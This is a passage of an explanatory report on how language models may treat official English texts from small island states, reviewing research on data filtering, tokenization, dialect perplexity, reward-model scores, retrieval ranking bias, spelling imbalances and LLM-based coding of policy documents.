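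Outside experts often help prepare these texts too. *Application of the interactive Leipzig Corpus Miner as a generic research platform* (Kahmann, Niekler and Wiedemann, 2021) reproduces the opening of The Gambia's first climate pledge, from 2015. The environment minister thanks the German development agency GIZ and the Climate and Development Knowledge Network, which had hired Climate Analytics, a research institute in Germany, to give the national team "technical assistance". The acknowledgement doesn't show who wrote which sentences, but the text that follows is standard diplomatic prose, in which the country "has the honour and pleasure to communicate" its plans.

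The Gambia is a small country on the African mainland, so it isn't one of the SIDS, but island governments have similar arrangements. The Regional Pacific NDC Hub, whose partners include GIZ, helps Pacific island states prepare and carry out the same kind of pledge. When foreign specialists help draft a document, its English is more likely to resemble what models were trained on, so a test that finds no gap on such a document would be weak evidence about text that islanders wrote alone.

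Kahmann and colleagues also found that the pledges differ in place names and subject matter. Before using software to group the pledges by subject, based on which words tend to occur together, they had to delete the names of countries and cities so that geography wouldn't dominate the groups. The resulting groups showed a clear divide between the mostly industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention and the rest. A few subjects gave surprising results. Island states scored highly on vulnerability to water-related hazards, as expected, but so did some states that the researchers had regarded as sceptical about climate protection.

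### Plans, speeches and submissions

Pieces of "official island writing" probably differ more from one another than a Fijian ministry's plan differs from a New Zealand ministry's. The table lists the differences that seem likely from the linguistic evidence, but nobody has measured them with a model.

| Text | Usual writers | What may be unfamiliar to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry plan | Civil servants, often with consultants | Local names, institutions and laws; in the Caribbean, a more formal style |
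| Leader's speech | The leader and a speechwriter | Greetings, blessings, metaphors and appeals |
| Community submission | Residents, fishers, church or village groups | Creole or second-language grammar, and local names without explanation |

The dialect research is most relevant to community submissions. A fisher in Barbados who answers a consultation may write much as she speaks, and no editor will standardise her grammar. A ministry's plan may also quote her, much as newspapers quote people in creole. A model may handle these quotations less well than the rest of the plan, and they may be the only lines in which residents speak for themselves.

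A ministry plan is in standard English, and its unfamiliar parts are mostly facts about the country, which is the problem the second view describes. A leader's speech is also in standard English, so a model's accuracy should not drop, but the speech has the most distinctive voice, which can be lost when a model summarises or rewrites it.

### Speeches from every government

Checking these expectations requires similar texts from many countries. The largest ready-made source is the UN General Debate Corpus, which Baturo and colleagues compiled from the speeches that governments give in New York each September. The first version contains 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014. Tuvalu speaks on the same occasion and to the same audience as China, so differences between the texts are less likely to come from the setting.

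UN General Debate speeches are probably more distinctive than other official writing. They don't lead directly to any decision, so governments can be franker than when they vote or negotiate. Baturo and colleagues note that small states in particular use the debate to raise disagreeable subjects. A model that can process the shield and sword imagery in Antigua's speech should have less trouble with the plainer style of a fisheries regulation, although the regulation will contain more local detail.

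#### Translation

Many delegates speak in a language other than English, and for those speeches the corpus uses the official English version by UN translators. The English in speeches from Cuba, Cabo Verde and France is therefore a translator's, so a comparison of Fiji with France would compare a Fijian speechwriter's prose with a UN translator's. Comparing countries whose delegates both speak in English, such as Jamaica and Britain or Fiji and New Zealand, avoids this problem but leaves out the islands that govern in Spanish, Portuguese or French.

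Translation might also hide a difference in wording. If a translator turned an unusual Portuguese phrase into familiar UN English, a model would never receive the original phrase.

#### Poor scans

For speeches from before 1992, the UN library holds only images of typewritten pages, which Baturo and colleagues describe as very poor in quality. Software had to convert the images into text, and it can misread letters and run words together. About 3,050 speeches, just over two-fifths of the total, are from those years, according to the yearly counts Baturo and colleagues publish. A misread word raises prediction loss even if the original sentence was ordinary.

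These errors don't affect all countries equally. Kiribati, Nauru and Tonga joined the UN in 1999 and Tuvalu in 2000, so all their speeches come from the cleaner period. More than 20 years of American and British speeches come from the poor scans. A researcher who averaged over the whole corpus would make the large countries' English look less predictable than it was, and could miss a real gap. Comparing speeches from the same year, from 1992 onwards, would solve this. It would also account for the drop in average speech length, from about 8,200 words in 1970 to 1,450 in 2014.

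#### Cleaning that removes local words

Researchers often simplify the speeches before they analyse them. Gurciullo and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations*, removed numbers, rare words and any character outside Latin-1, an older computer alphabet for Western European languages. Dropping the rare words cut the number of different words from 48,968 to 11,733. This made sense for their purpose of finding countries that talk about the same subjects.

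Restricting text to Latin-1 characters and dropping rare terms would remove much of the evidence needed to study local wording. Latin-1 includes the accented letters in "São Tomé" but not the "ā" in "Sāmoa". A term such as "Falekaupule", which probably only Tuvalu's delegates would use, could easily be too rare to keep. Island speeches prepared this way would look more like other countries' speeches than they are.

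### How predictable are these texts to a model?

No published study appears to have compared prediction loss on island states' official documents with the loss on similar documents from elsewhere. The perplexity figures from Lin and colleagues and from Hofmann and colleagues are for puzzles and tweets in African American Vernacular English. The linguistic evidence suggests that any difference in official prose would be much smaller, but that evidence comes from counts of constructions, while prediction loss depends on every token.

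If someone does find a difference, it may have little to do with English. Imagine a 500-token passage from a British coastal plan with an average loss of 2.0 nats. An island plan has the same wording, except that 25 of its tokens belong to local names with an average loss of 6.0 nats, while the British names in those places have a loss of 2.0. The extra loss is 25 × 4 = 100 nats, which raises the average by 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, to 2.2 nats. Perplexity goes up from 7.4 to 9.0, a rise of more than a fifth, although the grammar and style are identical. (These figures are invented.)

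The effect would shrink in a longer document, because a model can usually predict a name better once it has appeared. A researcher could also calculate the loss on names separately from the rest of the text. If the island plan were harder to predict only at the names, the cause would more likely be missing knowledge than unfamiliar English.

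## Why a change of wording alone can change a model's answer

Wording can affect a model before anyone uses it. Developers first choose the text it will learn from. Software splits that text into tokens, the model learns to predict them, and further training rewards it for answers that people like. Unfamiliar wording could put a text at a disadvantage at any of these stages. Researchers have found signs of this at most stages, but some of the effects are small, and most of the evidence concerns everyday dialects.

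### Choosing the training text

Much of the web consists of adverts, copied legal notices and computer code, so developers use filters to pick out better pages. One common type scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers already consider good. Pages by people who write differently from that text get lower scores, so fewer of them reach the model.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages, then ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Where local house prices were twice as high, scores were about one point higher on a 100-point scale. Together, the school and area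 characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject and style had larger effects. Among opinion articles, those about presidential elections scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words such as "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The scores had little to do with merit, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

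No one has run this filter on island documents. A ministry's plan would probably score well whichever country it came from, because it is long, formal and mostly in the third person. A leader's speech that uses "we" throughout might score slightly lower. The filter would be more likely to reject a fisher's short reply to a consultation.

Newer filters still tend to score dialects lower. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found that 13 of 16 filters scored web pages in AAVE lower than pages in mainstream American English. They also estimated that AAVE made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps the FineWeb pages that a classifier rates as educational.

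These counts are rough because the software that searched for AAVE was often wrong. When speakers of the dialect checked a sample of texts it had labelled AAVE in another collection, they recognised features of AAVE in fewer than half. One text was in Hawai'i Creole, so software built around American dialects may also mislabel other Pacific creoles.

Developers use such filters. *Apertus* (2025) lists FineWeb-Edu among the English training data for an openly developed model. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of documents. It reports that adapting an English filter to other languages introduced no bias on regional exam questions. But it compared the adapted filter with another filter, so the result doesn't show whether filtering itself disadvantages some regions.

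Regional differences look modest where researchers have measured them. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to infer who created them and where. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia. *QuRating* (2024) reports that selecting pages by writing style mildly favoured European websites.

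Lucy and colleagues also found that filters meant to keep only English pages can miss English from countries where it isn't the main language, because they assume each page uses a single language. Such a filter could reject a bilingual notice from Samoa's government even if its English was perfect.

Web datasets do contain some island text. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. The Caribbean had at least 50 documents on each of 14 cultural themes, though 50 is a very low threshold. An earlier version of the analysis, which used a sample with roughly a fiftieth of the English text, wrongly showed the region as blank.

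The researchers also reviewed 277 benchmarks on culture and found that, for 11 of the 14 themes, none covered the Caribbean. This gap could affect what models learn because, as Deas and colleagues point out, researchers mostly judge training data by how well the resulting model does on benchmarks. If a filter discarded most Caribbean pages, few of those scores would fall, and its developers might never notice.

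The remaining text may also come from very few websites. Al Ghussin and colleagues grouped documents by language and country, and in 34% of the groups more than half the documents came from one website. In a few groups, all the documents came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. A model trained on such pages would learn little about how a country's officials write.

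### Splitting the text into tokens

Yang found that newer models still do worse on the ReDial problems in AAVE than in SAE. Yang also looked for causes at each later step by comparing texts that had the same meaning in different dialects. To check that the meanings matched, Yang measured how similar the texts' embeddings, or numerical representations, were. Unrelated texts scored 0.41, tweets in AAVE and their SAE versions scored 0.92, and pairs generated by rule-based software scored above 0.98. Such scores rule out large differences in meaning but could miss a small one, such as a changed date.

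AAVE tweets needed an average of seven more tokens per 100 words than their SAE versions. English usually takes about 133 tokens per 100 words, so the increase is roughly 5%. A difference this small seems unlikely to cause many wrong answers.

Token counts are a poor guide to difficulty in other dialects. The table compares rule-generated texts with their SAE originals. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token.

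| Dialect | Length in tokens | Perplexity, as a multiple of SAE's |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | Shorter than SAE | 4.9 |
| Indian English | Shorter than SAE | 4.0 |
| AAVE | Longer than SAE | 3.1 |
| Appalachian English | Longer than SAE | 2.1 |
| Chicano English | Longer than SAE | 1.5 |

Singaporean English, the only one of these varieties from an island state, takes the fewest tokens but is the hardest to predict. Both results may occur because informal Singaporean English often leaves out words such as "is" and "the", which shortens the text. These words are also among the easiest to predict, so leaving them out raises the average loss per token.

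In an invented example, an SAE sentence has ten tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, for a total of 20. Two of the tokens are easy words with a loss of 0.1 nats each. Removing them leaves eight tokens with a total loss of 19.8 nats and an average of 2.475, so perplexity rises from 7.4 to 11.9 even though no remaining word has become harder to predict. In practice, the missing words probably also make the next ones harder to predict, so both effects likely contribute to the ratio of 4.9.

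Yang notes that higher token counts loosely correspond to lower household income in the United States. The groups Yang associates with the dialects that use more tokens earn less than the median, and the other two groups earn more. With only five dialects, this could easily be a coincidence. The software's rules for dropping words are a simpler explanation.

#### Reading one character at a time

If the way software splits words caused the accuracy gap, removing the splits should close it. Yang tested this by having nine fairly small models process the ReDial problems one character at a time. The gap between SAE and AAVE widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models' next-token predictions were also still more uncertain in AAVE than in SAE for 93% of the pairs.

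Yang then looked at the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Using only these numbers, a simple statistical classifier identified a problem's dialect at least 99% of the time with normal tokens and between 86% and 99.6% of the time with single characters, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore still distinguished the dialects when the text wasn't split into the usual tokens.

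The tokenizer could still be part of the cause, because these models were trained on ordinary tokens and switching to characters afterwards cannot undo any effect those tokens had on training. But the test shows that giving a finished model a better tokenizer would probably not solve the problem.

### Learning from the same problem in two dialects

Yang next measured how well nine models predicted the problems themselves. These were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. All nine had a higher loss on AAVE, by an average of 0.56 nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so if the SAE version has a loss of L, the ratio between the two perplexities is:

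e^(L + 0.56) ÷ e^L = e^0.56 ≈ 1.75

AAVE problems therefore had a perplexity about 75% higher, which means that models typically gave the correct next token only 57% as much probability in AAVE. The 75% increase is close to the 86% implied by Lin and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 70B, although Yang used smaller models.

In training, a high loss on a text leads to larger corrections, so it does not necessarily mean that the model learns little from the text. To see what those corrections would be, Yang compared gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's internal numbers, how the loss on a text would change if that number increased slightly. Training uses this list to adjust the numbers so that the loss falls. If two texts have similar gradients, learning from them would change the model in similar ways.

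Yang measured the similarity between two gradients, g and h, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g · h) ÷ (|g| × |h|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means training on either text would push the model in the same direction, and 0 means the two directions have nothing in common. Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers before comparing them, because a full gradient has billions of entries.

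Problems in Standard American English (SAE) and their African American Vernacular English (AAVE) versions had an average gradient similarity of only 0.35, while unrelated SAE problems had a similarity of 0.57. If models learned mainly from content, two versions of the same problem should have similar gradients. Yang also changed the SAE problems in other ways to see how large this difference was.

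| Text compared with an SAE problem | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original's | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | not applicable | 0.57 |
| Same problem, 5% of characters replaced at random | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Same problem, 5% extra characters | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters missing | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| Same problem in AAVE | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Same problem, random capitals | 1.41 | 0.34 |
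| Same problem, alternating capitals | 0.92 | 0.29 |

(The perplexity figures are medians over a larger set of models, which is why the one for AAVE is 1.65 instead of 1.75.)

By this measure, writing a problem in AAVE changes what a model would learn from it about as much as deleting 15% of its characters. Yang concludes that form matters more than content in these gradients. That is probably right, but it is less surprising than the comparison makes it look. Unrelated ReDial problems share features such as a multiple-choice format and similar instructions. A gradient also covers every token, and most tokens reflect phrasing more than the facts of the problem. It would help to know whether unrelated AAVE problems also have similar gradients, which would suggest that dialect mattered more than the choice of problem.

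A pair's gradient similarity had almost no correlation (−0.013) with whether the model answered both versions correctly. Yang takes this as evidence that harder problems do not explain the low similarity. It also means that the gradients have no clear link to the loss of accuracy.

If the result holds for other kinds of text, a model might be less able to recall facts it learned from documents in one style when a question uses another. That could affect an islander who asks in everyday English about a formal policy document more than an official whose question is in much the same English as the document.

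### Rewarding good answers

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers often use a reward model, a second model they train to score answers the way people would. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. If the reward model scored one dialect lower, the chatbot could pick up the same bias.

Yang gave ten reward models the ReDial problems in both dialects, each time with the same correct answer. The scores should have been the same, but eight of the ten models gave the two versions significantly different average scores. Scores were higher with the SAE version for programming problems and with the AAVE version for logic and planning, with no clear difference for arithmetic. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

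Further training could also reverse a reward model's preference between dialects. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored answers to SAE problems higher, while one built on the chatbot version scored answers to AAVE problems higher. Training a chatbot with reward models this inconsistent is unlikely to make it consistently biased against AAVE, but it won't correct a bias from earlier training either.

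In another test, Yang gave the reward models single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in SAE, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The difference may have little to do with dialect, since "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any variety of English.

Because the answer was the same in each pair, these tests show whether the wording of a question affects the score, but not whether reward models give lower scores to answers written in a regional style. That untested effect might matter most for drafting. If reward models do score such answers lower, chatbots would learn to avoid the style, which could contribute to the standardised rewriting described under the third view.

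### From the question to the answer

A language model processes a question through a series of layers, each with its own hidden state. Yang compared the hidden states for the original ReDial problems with those for several altered versions. In the last layer, the versions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) were the closest to the originals. Yet AAVE lowered accuracy the most, by 3.09 percentage points, while random noise and translation lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points.

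This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that two of their three models handled misspelled problems better than AAVE problems. The hidden state for an AAVE problem could stay close to that of the original because most of the problem is the same, even if the model misinterprets the one phrase that determines the answer.

The exact figures need checking, though. Yang's translations covered six languages, including Khmer and Yoruba, and it would be surprising if small models lost so little accuracy on those. The 3.09-point figure also matches GPT-5.5's loss on the same problems in a separate test, which may be a coincidence.

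Measures of uncertainty don't predict accuracy well either. Problems with alternating capitals had a lower perplexity per token than the originals, probably because the capitals break words into small pieces, many of which are easy to guess from the piece before. Comparing perplexity is therefore risky when two texts split into tokens very differently.

### What the study leaves open

Yang describes the results as a "dialect tax" that accumulates at every stage. The study measured a difference at every stage, but it can't show that the differences add up, because Yang trained no models and so couldn't change one stage and see whether the final gap shrank. That test would require training at least two models that were identical except for, say, the amount of AAVE in their data.

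Most of the tests also used small open models, because researchers can't inspect the gradients and hidden states of commercial ones. Larger models may behave differently. The token and perplexity comparisons covered five dialects, but the tests of character-level reading, gradients and accuracy compared only SAE with AAVE.

The evidence is strongest for prediction loss and accuracy, where all the models Yang tested did worse on AAVE. It is weaker for tokens, because the differences are small and go in both directions. It is weakest for reward models.

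### British spelling as a test of edited prose

Most island governments that work in English use mainly British spelling, so a comparison of British and American English is closer to their situation than a comparison with AAVE. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) made that comparison at several stages in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* They collected 1,813 pairs of British and American forms. Most are spelling differences, such as "colour" and "color", and some are different words, such as "flat" and "apartment".

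American forms were more common than British ones in all six collections of training text examined. Where spellings differed, the American one accounted for an average of 73% to 87% of uses, depending on the collection. American forms were also more common in all 21 collections of data used to turn models into chatbots. British spellings usually took 3% to 5% more tokens than their American equivalents, and British words took 13% to 19% more.

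Nayeem and Rafiei also measured prediction loss with pairs of short sentences, such as "The word is" followed by the British or the American spelling. They kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. The British version had a higher loss in all ten models, by 0.19 to 0.30 nats per token in base models and 0.23 to 0.42 in chatbots.

These figures would be much smaller for a real document, because the spelling makes up a large part of such a short sentence. If the sentence has eight tokens and the gap is 0.2 nats per token, the British spelling adds about 1.6 nats in total. At that rate, ten British spellings on a 500-token page would add 16 nats, or 0.032 per token, which raises perplexity by about 3%. Even that may be too high, since a model can assign "centre" a higher probability when "labour" and "programme" appear earlier on the page.

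This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that spelling has a tiny effect on predictability compared with AAVE's 75%. Spelling therefore seems unlikely to make a model misunderstand a coastal plan. Nobody has measured how the other features of official island English affect loss.

The imbalance has a more visible effect on what models write. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o fairly formal questions, their software classified 79% of its answers as closer to American than British English. When they requested British English, the share fell to 45%. Asking for British English therefore helps, but an official who wants it still needs to check the draft.

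A country that developed its own model wouldn't necessarily avoid these patterns. StableLM 2, a model from a British company, split every word in the British and American lists exactly as GPT-4 did, because its tokenizer was based on OpenAI's. A Caribbean or Pacific developer would probably also start from an existing tokenizer and inherit any imbalance in it.

### Rare place names and local terms

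The names of places and local institutions may affect a model more than spelling or grammar, because island documents contain many that are rare elsewhere. The most common kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that most often appear side by side in sample text. A rare name such as Tuvalu's "Falekaupule" therefore almost certainly stays in several pieces, whereas a name as common as "London" becomes a single token.

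Neither study measured how this affects a model's understanding. Nayeem and Rafiei left names out when they scored whole passages as British or American. Yang's comparisons couldn't test names either, because rewriting a text in another dialect normally leaves them unchanged. The closest evidence is that British words take 13% to 19% more tokens, but "flat" and "lorry" are far more common than any Tuvaluan term.

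Splitting a name into pieces probably does little harm by itself. Earlier research that Yang built on found that models can handle text split in ways that did not occur in their training data. How often the whole name appeared in that data, and in what context, matters more. If the data included hundreds of documents about the Falekaupule, the model can recognise the word from its pieces, but with only two such documents it will have little to connect the pieces to, however few there are. In that case, the remedy is a short definition placed next to the document, as the second view suggests.

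A model can misread a local term made up of ordinary words, and neither the token count nor the prediction loss would necessarily reveal the mistake, because each word is common and easy to process. In the Bahamas, for example, "the Family Islands" means all the islands except the two most populous. A model that has not learned this could mistake the phrase for a tourism slogan, much as the High Seas Treaty bot mistook "common heritage of mankind" for an expression of general goodwill.

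## What happens when models search, code and summarise official documents

Officials are more likely to ask a model to find passages in a large collection, sort policies into categories, or condense hundreds of submissions into a page than to interpret a single sentence. These tasks can disadvantage a country even when the model would handle its documents well. For example, if a search ranks other passages higher, the model never receives the country's text.

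The effect of wording is easiest to isolate in search, because researchers can reword a passage or a question without changing its meaning. Studies of coding and summarising mostly compare texts that differ in subject as well as wording.

### How a small ranking penalty can remove a country's position

Search systems like the one in the High Seas Treaty bot rank passages by how closely their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, match the question's. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, the formula Yang used to compare gradients. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (3, 4) and a passage's is (4, 3), multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each embedding has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.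 A passage with the embedding (5, 0) would score 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60.

Only the highest-ranked passages go to the model. Suppose an official asks what states have proposed on funding, and the prompt has room for two passages. The table gives invented scores for three passages, with and without a 0.02 penalty for the style of the island states' proposal.

| Passage | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
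|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's summary of the talks | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Proposal from an alliance of island states | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Proposal from a group of rich states | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The penalty replaces the islands' proposal with the rich states' proposal as the second document the model receives, after the summary. The answer then omits the islands' position unless the summary mentions it. The reply would still be fluent, and the official would see no obvious sign that anything was missing.

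The same penalty would have changed nothing if the islands' proposal had scored 0.85, or if the prompt had room for all three passages. So a style penalty in search would probably leave most answers unharmed but seriously harm a few. Naming the islands in the question should also help, as it seemed to when Ziegler and colleagues asked the bot specifically about the Pacific SIDS.

### Which styles of document rank lower

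*Writing Style Matters* (2024) tests whether search methods rank a passage lower because of its writing style. The study used Wikipedia passages that answer questions people had typed into Google. GPT-4o rewrote each passage in nine styles, and ten search methods ranked the original and its rewrites by similarity to the question. The rewrites were meant to keep the same content, so differences in rank should come mainly from the wording.

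Most of the newer search models gave the highest rank to either the original Wikipedia text or a version in clear, simple language. They ranked informal and emotive versions lowest, including those with emojis and slang, with personal anecdotes, or with metaphors and storytelling. A ministry's plan is closer in style to Wikipedia than to these versions, so it should rank well. A leader's speech built on metaphors and appeals might rank below a dry news report about it.

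The study also scored each search method for unfairness:

unfairness = (highest average rank − lowest average rank) × standard deviation of the average ranks

A method that treated all ten versions alike would score 0, and one that always put them in the same order would score about 26. The scores ranged from 1.1 for BM25, an older method that matches keywords, to 19.3 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a newer model. Two search models built on the same language model, Mistral 7B, also scored very differently, which suggests that the bias depends largely on how developers train a model for search. A government that commissions a chatbot could therefore avoid some of the bias by comparing several search models on its own documents.

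These results don't show how often a passage would be left out of an answer. The ten versions were ranked only against one another, so even the lowest-ranked version may have scored almost as high as the top one. In a real collection, the difference would matter only if another passage scored in between. The anecdotal and emotive versions were also longer than the originals, so length may explain part of their low ranks.

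#### Does unfamiliar wording cause the penalty?

If search models favour predictable text, island documents with many unfamiliar words could rank lower. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested for this preference by having Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying amounts of randomness. More randomness made the wording less predictable while keeping the meaning almost the same, and the search models gave the less predictable versions lower relevance scores.

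The researchers then used a statistical method designed to control for small differences in meaning. Across six search models and three document collections, the estimated effect of less predictable wording was negative in 16 of 18 cases and statistically significant in ten of those 16. The effect was usually weak, but the three-passage example shows that a weak effect can decide which of two closely matched passages reaches the model.

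Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute this explanation. They compared search models before and after training on MS MARCO, a large, commonly used set of search questions. On scientific claims, before this training, the Contriever model ranked the human-written version of the right passage first 27.7% of the time and the machine-written version first 22.7% of the time. Its preference reversed after the training, when the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Xion and Nejdl also used the search models themselves to measure predictability, and it agreed with the models' relevance rankings only about as often as chance.

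On this evidence, prediction loss is a poor guide to how an island document will rank. Neither study changed place names or local terms, which could raise or lower a document's rank. A passage containing the rare word "Falekaupule" should be easy to find by searching for that word, but harder to find by asking about "local councils in Tuvalu".

### When the question is worded differently

Many other tests change the wording of the question but not the documents. They are more relevant to islanders who use a chatbot than to how models treat island governments' texts. In *Writing Style Matters*, most search models favoured documents written in the same style as the question, so a fisher and a minister who ask the same thing in different styles may get different passages.

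Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite thousands of questions. In the worst case, making questions less formal lowered a standard measure of search success by 40%, from 0.25 to about 0.15. But the informal versions were also much longer, because they included phrases such as "I'm kinda curious!", and the added length may explain some of the drop. Questions with more elaborate wording also did worse. For instance, replacing "new movie" with "upcoming cinematic production" makes a question sound more official but also makes it harder to match.

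In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), Tang, Deas and colleagues found that all six search methods they tested ranked the right reply lower when a health question had features of AAVE. They took 4,999 questions in mainstream American English, used software to add the dialect features, and searched for the matching reply among 112,165 answers from doctors. They acknowledge that software imitates the dialect imperfectly, but they also found a gap when they used real questions.

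Tang and colleagues also wrote pairs of political questions about the same news story, one leaning left and one leaning right. Every search method returned more articles that shared the question's leaning. If the same holds for treaties, a critical question should bring up critical passages. But when Ziegler and colleagues called the High Seas Treaty's impact-assessment process a UN failure, the bot defended the process, perhaps because the politely worded official documents contained few critical passages.

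The wording of a question can make a model's answer less accurate even when its search finds the right document. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) measured search and answer accuracy separately, using 400 questions about people's email archives. Software converted the questions into Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English, and checks removed versions that asked for something different. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by between 2.6 percentage points (Singaporean English) and 3.9 points (Indian English). On average, the search found the right email only 0.9 points less often, so most of the loss occurred after the search had succeeded.

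The study also tested agents, models that carry out tasks such as sending emails. Formal requests lowered their success by 12 to 14 points, mainly because the agents left out required actions. Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, lowered it by 11 to 22 points. Formal prose may therefore be a poor way to instruct an agent, even if models can easily answer questions about it, as Truong and colleagues' results suggest. Diplomats everywhere write formally and indirectly, so this could affect a large foreign ministry as much as a small one.

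Some large gaps in search accuracy reflect differences in subject as well as wording. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested searches for farming advice in Bengali. A search model found the right document for 97% of formal safety questions but only 9% of farmers' everyday questions. The paper attributes the whole difference to register. However, the safety questions mostly named the thing to look up, while the farmers described symptoms that the search had to connect to a disease or pest. The farmers' questions would therefore have been harder to match to the right document even if they had been written in formal Bengali.

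### Coding texts about different regions

Coding here means labelling texts by category, for example by whether a climate plan mentions sea walls or asks for foreign funding. Researchers use it to compare many documents, and models can do it far faster than people.

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to identify features such as dancing, fasting or psychological discomfort, and the researchers compared their labels with those of human experts. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that were right with the share of the true features it found. A perfect score is 1, and the best model reached only 0.41 on the main set of 115 features.

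Six of the seven models did better on texts about some regions than on others. The table lists the statistically significant differences involving Oceania or North America for the five models that showed them when given the text itself.

| Model | Regions on which it did better than on Oceania | Regions on which it did better than on North America |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Africa | Africa, South America, Middle East, Middle America and the Caribbean |
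| Qwen 3 | Middle America and the Caribbean | Middle East, Middle America and the Caribbean |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Africa, Europe | None |
| GPT-5 Nano | None | Africa, Asia, South America, Middle East, Middle America and the Caribbean |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | Africa |

Models scored low on Oceania, but four models also scored low on North America, and three of those four did better on Middle America and the Caribbean. A shortage of online text about a region can't easily explain that pattern, so the low scores for Oceania are limited support for the idea that models handle texts about Pacific islands badly.

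The regional differences were also small. After adjusting for text length, readability and other factors, Goodall and colleagues estimate that texts about Oceania scored about 0.04 lower. For comparison, asking models to label related features in groups instead of one at a time changed most models' scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The researchers say the cause of the regional differences is unclear but could be differences in writing conventions, the complexity of the rituals or the models' training data.

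A text about Samoa may have been written by an American anthropologist, so its region reflects its subject more than how Samoans write. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of subject. Neither a text's reading level nor the variety of its vocabulary significantly affected scores, so these results don't support the idea that unusual prose was the problem.

Perplexity Sonar, the remaining model with regional differences, did better on Europe than on six other regions, including Oceania. It was the only one that could search the web. Unlike the other models, it was given only the names of the ritual and culture and the source details, and had to find the rest online. Its result is evidence of unequal information on the web, as the second view would predict, and not of difficulty with a text.

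Two other findings could matter more for policy documents. The best models scored above 0.60 on some features that texts usually state outright, such as dancing, but below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. A model might therefore reliably detect a request for money in a submission but miss the anger in a politely worded statement. Models also tended to report features that weren't in the text, while the human coders more often overlooked features. A model that made this error with a climate plan would credit a government with commitments it had never made.

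### Monitoring policy in six countries

The European Commission and the OECD maintain the STIP Compass, a database of science and innovation policies. National experts fill in a survey about each policy, choosing from fixed lists of policy instruments, target groups and themes, and link to web pages as evidence. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could fill in the survey from those pages, using 845 policies from Canada, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Türkiye.

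The reported 84% to 95% agreement with the experts is the share of policies for which at least one of the model's labels matched one of the experts'. A model can meet that standard while getting most labels wrong. For target groups, where the figure was 95%, the experts chose an average of 4.5 of the 33 categories per policy and GPT-4o chose 5.6. A program that picked five of the 33 at random would match at least one of four expert labels half the time, and one that always picked the most common labels would match more often.

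An 85% result is harder to reach for policy instruments, because experts usually chose only one or two labels. But GPT-4o assigned nearly twice as many instruments as the experts. Some of the extra labels may be correct ones that the experts missed, but others may be overreporting of the kind Goodall and colleagues found.

Agreement did not vary much by country, ranging for instruments from 80% in Germany to 88% in South Korea and Türkiye. The share of policies with usable text varied more. The researchers excluded policies with no web link or with fewer than 200 tokens of text, which removed 25% of Germany's policies and 47% of Türkiye's. Reporting accuracy only for the remaining policies can make a monitoring system look fair even if it leaves out nearly half of one country's policies.

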